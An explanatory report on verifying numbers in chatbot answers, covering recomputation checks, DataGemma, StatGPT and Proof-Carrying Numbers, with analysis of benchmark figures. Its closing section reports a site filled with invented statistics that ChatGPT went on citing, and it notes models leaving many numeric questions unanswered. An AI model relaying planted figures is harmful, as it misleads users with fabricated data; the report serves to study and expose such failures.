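Code makes the arithmetic reliable but not the inputs or the formula. A program that assumes deposits at the start of each year will return $1,056,211.38 every time. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) lists six ways that code written to answer questions about tables can fail. Two, invalid code and a crash, are easy to notice. The other four produce a normal-looking number. The program picks the wrong values from the table, combines the right values incorrectly, gets the scale wrong, or gets the sign wrong.

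Medical calculations depend heavily on having the right formula. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, studied a benchmark based on 55 calculators that doctors use. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model that could run Python code, scored 51.9%. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the right formula to each question, it scored 81.5%, so access to code had not made up for a missing formula. Some of the remaining errors were arithmetic, because he hadn't told the model to use Python.

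A model often recalls a real formula that isn't the one the question requires. For example, there are 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function. Using the older one when the question requires the newer one is much like a wrong-series error, and the result can look just as convincing.

Wang and colleagues combined both remedies by looking up the formula in a library and running the calculation in Python. On questions that use an equation, GPT-4o's score rose from 44% to 64%. The best model they tested, Qwen3-14B, reached 78%, so it still got more than a fifth of the answers wrong.

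The calculator can also be wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the programs behind the benchmark's answers. One program looked for "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it. Anyone who checked an answer with the same program would have repeated the mistake.

### Repeating the calculation

To recompute an answer, the checker first compares each input, including its unit and the period it covers, with the question or its source. The checker then writes out the formula and every assumption, such as when the deposits arrive. A spreadsheet does the calculation without rounding intermediate results, and the rounding test shows whether the chatbot's figure is an acceptable rounding of the result.

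If the figures differ, the checker can try the obvious alternative assumptions before deciding that the model miscalculated. For savings, these are deposits at the start or end of the period, and monthly or annual compounding. A match to the cent is strong evidence that the model used a different assumption. If the answer doesn't show its formula, the checker can ask for it but should test it, since it may not be the one that produced the number.

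A spreadsheet is a better check on a chatbot's calculation than a second chatbot. The chatbots in the ORCA test tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.65. The highest correlation, between Claude and DeepSeek, implies when combined with their overall scores that DeepSeek was also wrong on about 77% of the questions Claude got wrong, compared with 48% if their failures had been unrelated. The two might still give different wrong numbers, which would at least show the user that one of them had made a mistake.

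### Limits, size and units

Repeating a calculation doesn't test whether the formula was right. One ORCA question asked for the area of a six-pointed star with sides of 5 cm. DeepSeek used the wrong formula and got 21.65 cm², and a calculator would give the same result with that formula. But the hexagon in the middle of the star has an area of 65 cm², so the whole star must be larger than that. The right answer is 129.9 cm². A bound like this can expose a wrong method because it comes from the problem rather than from the model's working.

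A good bound is easy to calculate and close to the answer. For the retirement question, the savings must come to more than the $232,000 paid in, but almost any wrong answer would also be above that amount. A much narrower range comes from assuming that the deposits are made at the end of each year, which gives $1,009,920, or at the start, which gives $1,056,211.

Checking only the order of magnitude catches far less. It would have caught the 2.27 billion lottery draws, which is ten times too many, but none of the wrong bank balances. It would also miss most errors like Qwen3.5-2B's, which averaged 1.1%. Checking whether the last digit should be odd or even wouldn't help much either, because about 90% of that model's wrong last digits had the right parity.

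Checking units catches some large errors. Wang and colleagues mention a blood creatinine result of 134 micromoles per litre that is entered into a formula as 134 milligrams per decilitre. The correct conversion is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the input is almost 90 times too high. Similarly, treating the 5% annual rate on the $50,000 deposit as a monthly rate would give $120,331 after 18 months. Writing "per year" beside the rate and "months" beside the term makes the mismatch visible. But a unit check can't settle the LED question, because both readings multiply volts by amperes and give a power.

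### Totals that must add up

The parts of a breakdown in an answer should add up to the total, apart from a small rounding error. If eight percentages are rounded to one decimal place, their sum can differ from 100 by up to 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 points. ORCA's error shares add up to exactly 100.0.

The scores by subject are a better test, because the paper also gives the number of questions in each subject. Multiplying the two gives the number of correct answers, which should agree with the overall score. It does for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, but not for DeepSeek:

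| Subject | Questions | DeepSeek's score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 57 | 10.5% | 6 |
| Engineering and construction | 27 | 44.4% | 12 |
| Finance and economics | 43 | 48.8% | 21 |
| Health and sports | 67 | 47.8% | 32 |
| Mathematics and conversions | 147 | 74.1% | 109 |
| Physics | 128 | 31.3% | 40 |
| Statistics and probability | 31 | 64.5% | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 48.0% | 240 |

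The paper gives DeepSeek an overall score of 52.0%, or 260 correct answers out of 500, but its subject scores add up to only 240. Either the overall score or at least one of the subject scores must be wrong. DeepSeek's error shares suggest that the overall score is right. The paper attributes 32.1% of its errors to precision and 36.3% to calculation. Both percentages are possible with 240 wrong answers, but neither is possible with the 260 that the subject scores imply. The mistake is most likely in biology and chemistry, where DeepSeek's reported score amounts to 6 correct answers and the other four chatbots scored between 40% and 61%. With 26 correct answers, DeepSeek would have scored 46% there and the total would be right, though only the original data could confirm this.

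A mismatched total proves that something is wrong. But a model can easily invent a breakdown that adds up to 100%, so a correct total is only weak evidence that the figures are real.

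## DataGemma: checking a model's statistics against a database

Someone has to look up a calculation's inputs to check them, because repeating the calculation can't show that an input was wrong. An answer about a single country may contain a dozen figures, each from a different table. In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, an experimental set of language models meant to automate the lookup. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. In the first, a model writes its answer and a program puts a database value next to each statistic. In the second, the program fetches the data before a model writes the answer.

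Much better models have since replaced the ones Google used, so the older models' error rates are mainly of historical interest. The lookup failures are more useful to know about, because any automatic check has to match a sentence to one entry among millions.

### Data Commons

The database behind DataGemma is Data Commons, Google's free collection of public statistics. In 2024 it held more than 250 billion data points from the United Nations, census bureaus, health ministries and similar bodies. Google Cloud later put the total at over 400 billion, from more than 100 providers. The Data Commons team converts the datasets to a common vocabulary so that one program can search them together.

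In 2024 Data Commons had over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States as a whole and over 100,000 for US counties, but far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world. Because coverage is uneven, the total number of data points is a poor guide to whether the database has a particular figure.

Users can type questions in ordinary language. A language model translates the question into the database's terms but doesn't alter the data, so every value returned is in the database. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore see "no fears of hallucinations", which is right for fabricated values. But the model can mistranslate the question and retrieve the wrong value, giving the user a wrong-series error with an official source attached.

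### The first method: a figure with a question beside it

Google calls the first method Retrieval Interleaved Generation. *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* (Chen and Ramaswami, 2024) illustrates it with the population of California. An ordinary model writes that the state has 39 million people. DataGemma writes the same figure together with a question, "What is the population of California?", in a format that a program can find and remove.

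The program then identifies the variable the question is about by comparing the meaning of the wording with the variables in the database, so the two don't have to use the same words. It recognises places by their names, and uses fixed text patterns to spot requests for a ranking, a comparison or a rate of change. It uses these parts to fill in one of a small number of templates, such as "How many XX in YY", and requests the value. The question should also include a date if the sentence has one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't explain how the program handles dates, which matter because a 2020 value is the wrong answer to a question about 2015.

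In the last step, the program deletes the question and shows the database value and its source next to the model's figure. Chen and Ramaswami instead say that the database value replaces the model's. A reader who sees only the replacement can't tell whether the two figures disagreed and has to trust the lookup.

To teach the models this format, the researchers began with about 700 questions and kept about 400 answers that contained statistics. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, added the database questions, and human reviewers corrected them. In one answer, about the 736 million people who lived on less than $1.90 a day in 2015, the added question didn't mention a place, so the reviewers inserted "around the world" to give the program a place to look up.

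The design has two gaps. First, the model bases its database question on the sentence it wrote, which may not answer what the user asked. If someone asks for quarterly growth and the model gives annual growth, its database question will probably be about annual growth too, and the returned value will seem to confirm the answer. Second, as Chen and Ramaswami acknowledge, the model never receives the database value as input. If it writes that a town of 50,000 has twice as many people as its neighbor, and the lookup changes 50,000 to 30,000, "twice as many" stays in the text.

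### Testing the first method

The researchers wrote 101 test questions by hand. Of these, 96 involved statistics, including 22 harder ones such as which counties with a median age over 40 have the highest asthma rates. The other five, including a request for a haiku about data, tested whether the extra training had damaged the models' other abilities. The people who checked the first method's figures also help import data into Data Commons. None of them were authors, but the researchers also say that their own team did most of the evaluation.

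The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote 366 statistics for which Data Commons returned a value. The model's figure was right in 4.9% of these cases, and the database value was right in 57.7%. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote 114 such statistics. Its figure was right in 16.7% of cases, and the database value was right in 58.8%.

The two models also come from different generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The percentages don't show how accurate the models were before the extra training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the extra training made the models write more statistics, and that the smaller one became more prone to making things up.

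The results also include how often both figures were right and how often both were wrong, which is enough to fill in a two-by-two table for each model. For example, the database value was right in 57.7% of the smaller model's cases and both figures were right in 2.2%, so only the database value was right in 55.5%. The numbers in brackets are counts calculated from the percentages.

| | Smaller model: database right | Smaller model: database wrong | Larger model: database right | Larger model: database wrong |
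|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's figure right | 2.2% (8) | 2.7% (10) | 9.7% (11) | 7.0% (8) |
| Model's figure wrong | 55.5% (203) | 32.5% (119) | 49.1% (56) | 27.2% (31) |

The four cells add up to only 92.9% for the smaller model and 93.0% for the larger, which leaves 26 and 8 statistics unaccounted for. The missing shares, 7.1% and 7.0%, exactly match the shares of statistics that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report as having an irrelevant question, meaning one that didn't properly describe the figure in the sentence. They count these among the cases where both figures were wrong, but the raters seem to have left them out of the table. The smaller model had 26 irrelevant questions and 97 wrong responses from the database, 123 in all, which is more than the 119 cases in the both-wrong cell.

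### What a mismatch proves

The smaller model's figure differed from the database's in 332 cases, assuming that two wrong figures were never the same. The model's figure was wrong in 97% of these mismatches, but it was also wrong in 95% of all the cases in the table, so seeing a mismatch gave a reader very little extra reason to doubt it. A mismatch was somewhat more informative for the larger model, which was wrong in 92% of mismatches and 82% of all its cases.

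A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the database value is right. The database value was right in 61% of the smaller model's mismatches and 59% of the larger model's. An editor who always used it would have corrected 203 of the smaller model's figures and replaced 10 correct ones with wrong ones. For the larger model, the counts would have been 56 and 8. That is a large improvement, but the editor would also have replaced one wrong number with another in 119 of the smaller model's mismatches and 31 of the larger model's.

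Of the 37 figures that the two models got right, 18 appeared next to a wrong database value. This did little harm overall because the models were so rarely right, but with a better model the harm could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a model gets 80% of its figures right, the database value is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 figures, only the model would be right on 32, only the database on 12, and neither on 8. The model would then be right in 32 of the 52 mismatches, and an editor who always used the database value would lower the accuracy from 80% to 60%.

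Agreement between the two figures is better evidence than disagreement, but it could confirm very few cases, because both figures were right in only 8 of the smaller model's cases and 11 of the larger model's. Two correct figures also needn't be identical, so the comparison needs the rounding test.

### Wrong matches and missing data

The checker did not retrieve the right database value for 155 of the smaller model's statistics and 47 of the larger model's. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute 97 of the smaller model's failures and 24 of the larger model's to the Data Commons interface, which often returned a "somewhat related answer" because it lacked data for the closest one. They attribute another 26 and 8 to irrelevant questions from the model, and give no cause for the remaining 32 and 15. Most of the failures came from not matching the sentence to the right series, and there is no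 sign that the stored statistics were wrong.

The mutual fund experiments by Yadav and colleagues showed that returning a single value for a related quantity is especially risky. A database check should therefore show the full name of the variable, the place, the date and the source, and return nothing if it has no close match.

Data Commons often returned nothing. According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, only 23–24% of the models' questions returned a value. Their counts suggest higher shares of 46% (366 values for 793 questions) and 28% (114 for 407), but either way, more than half of the lookups returned nothing. The most common reason was that Data Commons didn't have the dataset, which affected 30% of the smaller model's questions and 37% of the larger model's. The interface also failed to understand 6% of the smaller model's questions and 19% of the larger model's.

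An empty result is not evidence that the model's figure is wrong. Data Commons could easily lack the birth rate for a small region outside the United States, even when the model has given it correctly. If the model invents a birth rate for a US county, the database is more likely to have a value that shows the error. Users who treat the absence of a warning as approval will therefore put the most trust in the figures that were checked least.

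### The second method: fetching the tables first

Google calls the second method Retrieval Augmented Generation. A DataGemma model breaks the user's question into up to 25 simpler ones for the database, in forms such as "What is $METRIC in $PLACE?", but doesn't answer the user itself. For a question about whether particular health conditions affect richer Californian counties, an example in the instructions lists median income, house prices and the prevalence of obesity, diabetes, asthma and several other conditions.

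The program fetches a table for each question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro receives all the tables along with the user's original query. This input can be very long, because a single comparison may cover 50 states or 194 countries over many years. In the researchers' examples, it averaged 38,000 tokens and reached a maximum of 348,000.

The researchers also tried giving the question-writing model a list of the variables in Data Commons, so that it would ask only for data that existed, but this worked worse. Some questions had hardly any relevant variables, while broad ones such as "healthiest countries" matched too many, and the model chose badly among them.

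They tested the method on the same 101 questions, with two sizes of question-writing model:

| | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with statistics from Data Commons | 24 of 101 | 29 of 101 |
| Quoted figures that were accurate | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Inferences that were accurate | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
| Inferences that were incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% |
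| Inferences that the data didn't support | 22.0% | 4.1% |

The 99% accuracy rate measures how well Gemini copied, because raters compared each figure with the table the program had fetched. A figure copied correctly from the wrong table still counted as accurate. Without the database, Gemini made only 28 statistical claims, of which 39% were accurate. Raters had no tables to compare those claims with, so they must have judged them another way, and the rise from 39% to 99% probably overstates the benefit of the database.

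Gemini made more mistakes when it drew conclusions from the figures. Some inferences were incorrect, such as leaving a country out of the top five when it belonged there. Others were unsupported, such as taking a median age of 35 to mean that a place had many young professionals and families. Sorting the table would reveal the first mistake, but no calculation would reveal the second, because many different populations have a median age of 35. Incorrect and unsupported inferences together made up 28% of the total with the smaller question-writer and 24% with the larger. These combined shares are much closer than the separate ones, so some of the difference between 6% and 20% may come from how raters distinguished wrong inferences from unsupported ones.

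About three quarters of the answers contained no statistics from Data Commons, mainly because data was missing or the DataGemma model wrote poor questions. Even when Data Commons returned tables, Gemini sometimes didn't use them.

Other raters, who had no connection with Data Commons, compared the answers with those of models without access to it. They preferred the first method's answers for 62% of the questions with the smaller model and 76% with the larger. For the second method, they looked only at answers that used the tables, and preferred 22 of 24 from the smaller model and all 29 from the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that people may simply like answers with statistics. If so, these preferences are poor evidence of accuracy, especially for the first method, where about 40% of the database values were not right.

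### Connecting newer models to the database

Google DeepMind's product page for DataGemma, *Generate answers with real data*, still describes it as fine-tuned Gemma 2 models. Google has since focused on giving other models access to Data Commons. In *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, Shah (2025) announced a way to connect it to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. MCP is a standard for connecting such systems to outside data. The first application was a tool for searching health financing data, built with the ONE Campaign, which promotes investment in Africa.

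In *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension*, Moscoe, Shah and Betts (2025) introduce a simple way to use the connection from Gemini's command-line program. They suggest comparing values from Data Commons with those from other tools, such as Google Search. In February 2026 Google began hosting the server for free, so users no longer had to run it themselves (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). All three announcements describe benefits, and two mention fewer hallucinations, but none gives a measured error rate.

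The closest measurement comes from a different database. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked leading models of late 2025 for 500 company figures, such as revenue in a given quarter. An agent with access to the database first looked up the company, then searched for the available series, and only then requested a value. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

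| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Without the database, Claude gave no answer to about 55% of the questions, so its low score doesn't mean that it gave wrong figures for 80% of them. Its search tool also returned only short extracts of web pages.

Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the data. They also drew every question from its database, so the agents never faced the missing data that left most of DataGemma's lookups empty. The scores are best read as a test of matching questions to the right values, and even under these favorable conditions the agents failed on about one question in ten.

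The agents still made matching errors, both in choosing a data series and in identifying the financial year. GPT-5.2 scored 80.2% without extended reasoning and nine points higher with it, a gain that Kim and Huang attribute mainly to more careful choice among the series in the database. Claude did 5.6 points worse on companies listed outside the United States, which they attribute to how companies name their financial years. A company whose year ends in March 2024 may call it 2023 or 2024, so an agent can find the right company and measure but return the figure for the wrong year.

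The benefit may also depend on how well organised the data are. An evaluation posted on Giving Compass, a philanthropy site, tested models on questions about public education and workforce data. The models answered different questions from the ones asked, and pointing them to the right sources and tools didn't improve the results.

In September 2026 the United Nations launched its own version of Data Commons, which AI agents can also query. It has nearly 44 million data points, according to *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users’ fingertips* (2026), a report by the UN's Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). At the launch, the UN children's agency, UNICEF, presented a test of six language models on global development indicators. Their average accuracy was 21.2%, as Loupia (2026) also reports in *L’ONU s’allie à Google pour préparer ses données mondiales*.

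*ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the test covered over 133,000 answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. About three in five answers contained no usable number, often because the model declined to give one. If UNICEF counted those answers as inaccurate, roughly half of the numbers the models gave were right. When UNICEF repeated the questions about two days later, models that gave a number both times gave the same one only about half the time. These results help explain why the UN wants models to look up its figures, but they don't measure how well the new platform does that.

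The platform records the source of each statistic, so a user can trace a figure to the UN body that published it. Prem Ramaswami, who leads Data Commons at Google, told reporters that models can misinterpret nuances and that a person should always review the results before citing or publishing them.

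## StatGPT and Proof-Carrying Numbers: taking the figure from the source

With DataGemma, a language model still wrote the numbers in the answer, and the database supplied a second figure or a table to copy from. Two other designs don't rely on the model to get the number right. In StatGPT, which the IMF opened to the public as a preview in June 2026, the model writes a database query and the database supplies the figure. In Proof-Carrying Numbers, which Aivin Solatorio of the World Bank proposed in September 2025, the model may write the figure, but a separate program compares it with a retrieved record before marking it as verified.

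### From a question to a query

The software company EPAM Systems showed the first version of StatGPT in October 2023 and developed the next one with the IMF. StatGPT relies on SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), an international standard for describing and exchanging statistics that the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD, Eurostat and other bodies support. SDMX gives each dataset a fixed set of dimensions, such as country, indicator and frequency. A combination of one code for each dimension identifies a single series.

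*Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB Data Portal* (Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the European Central Bank's (ECB) series for German inflation, whose key is ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR. M means monthly, DE means Germany and ANR means an annual rate of change. Replacing DE with IT gives the Italian series, so a query with one wrong code can return an accurate figure from the wrong series.

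StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of notes for an AI coding assistant, lists six steps for handling a question. The system tidies up the question, picks out the countries and dates, searches for a suitable indicator, chooses a dataset, checks that the data exist and runs the query. The indicator search combines keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement.

The answer appears as a table or chart with its source, a link to the original dataset and a list of the processing steps. Users can also open and change the filters, which show the country, indicator, frequency and period. In a simple example from Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*, someone asks for US unemployment over the last five years, but the filters run from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2025, which is six years. The filters make the extra year easy to see, which matters to anyone calculating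 a five-year average.

### What "no hallucinations" covers

Tebrake promises on his slides, "No hallucinations since you are generating a query that you control". Tebrake and colleagues write that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time".

As with Data Commons, the promise holds for the number itself, but the user's chance of getting the right answer depends on the query too:

P(right answer) = P(right query) × P(right value, given the right query).

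StatGPT makes the last term practically 1, but the model still has to write the right query, and the user has to notice if it is wrong.

The candidate datasets can measure very different things. In the guide's example, a user asks for Japan's government debt in 2023, and StatGPT asks whether they mean the *World Economic Outlook* or a dataset covering "portfolio investment in government debt securities". If the user picks the portfolio data, StatGPT asks in which countries Japan holds these investments. These are other governments' bonds held by Japanese investors, so they are not part of what Japan's government owes.

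Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but StatGPT's question in the guide doesn't mention gross and net debt, which differed by 25.7 percentage points in the example on Tebrake's slides. A user who chooses the *Outlook* could still get the wrong debt measure. Data Stewards makes the similar point that if dataset descriptions have gaps, a system may equate "inflation" with whichever indicator is easiest to find.

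The query also has to specify the right edition. An independent tool for connecting chatbots to IMF data, cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, lists old editions such as WEO_2025_OCT_VINTAGE only if the user asks for them. Someone checking a figure from the October 2025 *Outlook* would have to request that edition.

StatGPT can also search the web and answer questions from publications. Numbers from those sources don't come from a database query, so Tebrake's argument doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't fully cover sentences that the model writes about a table it has retrieved. In their notes, the developers call for exact values in such sentences, but this instruction doesn't verify that the model copied the values correctly.

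### How often similar systems choose the wrong series

Independent accuracy tests of StatGPT are hard to find. More than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 with eight datasets, according to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* (2024). EPAM's announcement mentions positive feedback but no error rate. Tests of similar systems show more about what can go wrong.

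ECB staff tested a prototype chatbot for the ECB's data portal on 525 questions. A model first rewrites the question, for example by replacing "last year" with 2024. A search program compares the rewritten question with descriptions of about 1,000 popular series and, if none fits, with those of about 300,000 series. A model then fills in the series keys and dates in a fixed query template.

Petracca and colleagues found that the search ranked the right series first for 55% of the questions about data and in the top five for 79%. Whenever the search found the right series, the query returned the right value. The search ranked the right dataset first for 82% of the questions, so in roughly a quarter of cases it found the right dataset but ranked the wrong series from it first.

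The prototype lists other possible series below its answer so users can correct it. Even so, 104 of the 525 answers did not include the right data, and another 31 gave data for questions outside the portal's scope. StatGPT may choose the right series more often, because it combines several kinds of search and can ask the user to clarify.

A more recent test shows how much the description of the data matters. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that fetched figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Claude attempted 30 tasks three times under each of four conditions. Each task named the dataset, so Claude only had to choose the right filters, such as the age group or the measure of GDP. An answer counted as correct only if the filters, format, values and unit were all right.

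| What Claude received | Correct answers | Wrong filters | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 25 of 90 | 39 | 46 of 71 |
| Task and description of the dataset | 46 of 90 | 4 | 23 of 69 |
| The same, with up to two retries and error messages | 69 of 90 | 2 | 21 of 90 |
| The same, with up to two retries but no error messages | 69 of 90 | 3 | 18 of 87 |

The description listed the dataset's dimensions, codes and units, and nearly eliminated wrong filters. This supports Tebrake and colleagues' call for statistical agencies to publish better metadata (information that describes the data). It also suggests that StatGPT's accuracy will depend on how well each agency describes its series.

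Retries helped just as much without error messages as with them. Error messages can show crashes, but not that a program fetched GDP at current prices when the user wanted real GDP. Some of the improvement from retries had little to do with statistics, because a safety check had rejected 15 of the 90 single-attempt programs for using a forbidden software module.

Even with retries, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without any warning. Not all of these would have misled a reader. With error messages, 15 of the 21 wrong answers had the wrong format or unit, and some of those probably contained the right numbers. But a wrong unit can still mislead, for example when an answer gives a change in per cent instead of percentage points.

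The marking also affects such scores. In an earlier run, the instructions left out details of the format the marking program required, and the score with error messages was 23.4 points lower. Necula corrected the instructions for the main run and reported both runs.

### A record for every number

StatGPT protects the figure as long as it stays in the returned table. Once a model writes a sentence about the table, it can miscopy the figure, round it badly or merge it with another. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) therefore checks the figure just before the answer appears on the screen.

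The program that retrieves the data gives the model a record for each value, in the form

⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata⟩.

The metadata can include the edition of the dataset. For Philippine economic growth in 2024, the record is

⟨clm_7ef6, GDP growth, PHL, 2024, 5.7, %, m⟩,

where PHL is the Philippines and m stands for the metadata. When the model uses the value in its answer, it has to enclose the number in a tag that contains the record's identifier. A separate program then finds the record and compares the two values under a stated rule. If they match, it displays the number with a mark and the details of its source. If they don't, it displays a warning.

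The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* contrasts the program's check of the figure itself with a citation, which identifies where the number supposedly came from. A model can cite the right table and still write the wrong figure.

An application can allow one or more of four rules. In the table, v is the number in the answer and r is the value in the record.

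| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = r | "5.7%" for a record of 5.7% |
| Rounded to d decimals | v and r are equal after both are rounded to d decimals | "6%" for 5.7%, if d = 0 |
| Alias | v × s = r, where s is an approved scale such as a thousand | "5.7 thousand" for 5,700 |
| Tolerance with a qualifier | v is within a fixed distance or a fixed percentage of r, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 6%" for 5.7%, if the distance is 0.5 |

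The right matching rule depends on how the number will be used. Solatorio suggests exact matches for doses of medicine and matches to one decimal place for economic growth. A publisher can attach its own rule to the data, which is safer than letting each application choose.

The exact-match rule can raise false alarms. In a demonstration, the World Bank's database returned Philippine growth of 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The program displayed a warning because the two numbers weren't identical, even though 5.69% is a fair rounding. The model had also written that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the retrieved data described it as a projection. The program didn't flag that wording because it checks only numbers.

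The rules also work poorly for large amounts. Solatorio's sample instructions give Philippine GDP in 2020 as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars. A journalist would write "$362 billion", but that fails the alias rule because 362 × 10⁹ does not exactly equal the recorded value. It also fails the rounding rule unless the application allows rounding to the nearest billion. "About $362 billion" would pass with a tolerance of 0.1%, since it is 0.07% too high.

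### What the guarantees cover

Solatorio proves several properties, and the proofs are short because each follows from how the program assigns its marks. *Soundness* means every verified number matches a record under an allowed rule. *Completeness* means the program marks every number that has a correct tag and matches its record. The system is also *fail-closed*, so a number never counts as verified if it has no tag, its tag refers to a nonexistent record, or its value doesn't match. Stricter rules can remove marks but never add them.

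The model can't add the mark itself either. If it writes "verified" or types a tick after a number, the program ignores it. The application still has to make its mark look different from a typed tick, or a reader could confuse the two.

These guarantees don't cover the rest of the sentence. The record contains the country and year, but the four rules compare only the value and its unit. If the model writes that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% in 2023 and attaches the record for the Philippines in 2024, the number passes. It also passes if the retrieval step fetched the wrong series. In both cases, the reader sees a wrong-series error marked as verified.

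The program could use the tag to insert the value itself, which would rule out copying mistakes but could hide a wrong choice of record. If the model writes 4.8% and attaches a record of 5.7%, it may have miscopied the number or attached the wrong record. A warning prompts someone to find out which. Inserting 5.7% without a warning could put a correct number into a sentence about something else, as DataGemma's replacements could.

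### A rounding rule that is too generous

The rounding rule as written is flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. At whole-number precision, it accepts an answer of 6.4% for a record of 5.7%, because both round to 6. Any answer from 5.5% to 6.4% would pass. In general, the rule can accept an error of almost one unit in the last place it keeps, which is almost twice what the rounding test allows.

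It can also reject a good answer. For example, 5.5% is a fair rounding of a recorded 5.46%, but at whole-number precision the record rounds to 5 and the answer to 6, so the program displays a warning.

A stricter rule rounds only the record, to the precision that the answer displays. If the answer has k decimals, it passes only if

v = round(r, k) and k ≥ d,

where d is now the smallest number of decimals that the publisher allows. For a record of 5.7% and d = 0, the two rules give these results:

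| Number in the answer | Rule as written | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | passes | passes |
| 6% | passes | passes |
| 6.0% | passes | fails |
| 6.4% | passes | fails |
| 5.74% | passes | fails |

To apply the stricter rule, the program has to read the number as text, because 6 and 6.0 have the same value but imply different precision. It should also limit k to the number of decimals in the record. Otherwise "5.70%" would pass against a recorded 5.7%, even if the unrounded figure is 5.69%.

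Solatorio concludes from the soundness proof that the program can't mark a fabricated value as verified. The proof is valid, but it only shows that a marked number satisfies the rule, so the conclusion is too strong when the rule is loose. Suppose a model tags the Philippine record but picks a growth rate at random from 0.0% to 9.9%. That rate has a 10% chance of passing the rule as written with d = 0, and a 1% chance of passing the stricter one.

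### Numbers without a record

Many figures in an answer have no record because the model calculated them. If two growth rates have records, the program can verify both, but not a claim that one country grew 2.4 percentage points faster than the other. The same applies to shares, averages and totals. Solatorio leaves such figures to future work and suggests that the program could repeat the calculation from the verified records.

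That would catch arithmetic errors, but the rules would have to cover rounding here too. Suppose an answer compares Philippine growth of 5.692% with a hypothetical rate of 3.249%. The difference is 2.443 percentage points, which rounds to 2.4. If the answer gives the rates as 5.7% and 3.2%, the difference appears to be 2.5. A program working from the unrounded figures should accept 2.4, but a reader who subtracts the rounded rates might think it was wrong.

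The program would still confirm a correct subtraction of two rates that cover different periods.

Another option is to have a data tool do the calculation. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, a server that gives AI systems access to the bank's data, has separate tools for fetching values and for aggregating them. If the aggregation tool returned each result with an identifier, the model could tag it like any other value. StatGPT can fetch a difference or share when an agency publishes it as a separate series. Otherwise someone still has to calculate it.

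Models can also leave a number untagged. The program then displays it without a mark or warning, whether the model copied it correctly, recalled it or invented it. Solatorio calls these "bare" numbers and acknowledges that they could be common if a model tags poorly. In an answer with eight marked numbers and two unmarked ones, a reader may not notice the difference, or may assume that the marks cover the whole paragraph.

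If the program instead highlighted every untagged number, readers would see many pointless warnings, because years, page numbers and phrases such as "G7 countries" also contain digits. It would also miss claims made in words, such as "growth has doubled".

How well this works in practice is an open question. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models added tags "with reasonable recall", but gives no figures for how many numbers the models tagged, how many errors the program caught or how readers interpreted the marks. The World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* provides the software and an example application, so developers can measure these things on their own data.

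### Which errors remain

| Error | StatGPT | Proof-Carrying Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Removed from figures that the database returns | Gets a warning if tagged, no mark if untagged, but may pass a loose rule |
| Low-precision value | Removed from figures that the database returns | Gets a warning under the exact or stricter rounding rule if tagged |
| Arithmetic error | Remains when the model calculates with the figures | Remains, without a mark |
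| Wrong-series error | Remains, but the user can inspect the filters | Remains, and can have a verified mark |

An application could combine the two designs by fetching the data with a structured query and then checking the numbers in the model's summary against what the query returned. It would still depend on the query to select the right series. A developer could make a wrong series easier to notice by having the program print the record's description next to the number, as in "5.7% (GDP growth, Philippines, 2024)". A reader who had asked about Indonesia would then see the mistake without opening a menu. For a debt ratio, the description would need to specify gross or net debt, and a reader who didn't know the difference would at least know what to look up.

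## A website of invented statistics that chatbots cited

StatGPT and Proof-Carrying Numbers rely on data that statistical agencies publish, but a chatbot that searches the open web can take figures from anyone's page. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how AI search tools pick their sources, filled a new website called StateGlobe with tens of thousands of pages of invented statistics. *Publish stats, get cited* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still opening those pages seven months later to answer users' questions. By then some of the numbers had appeared in an academic paper and a bank's investment research.

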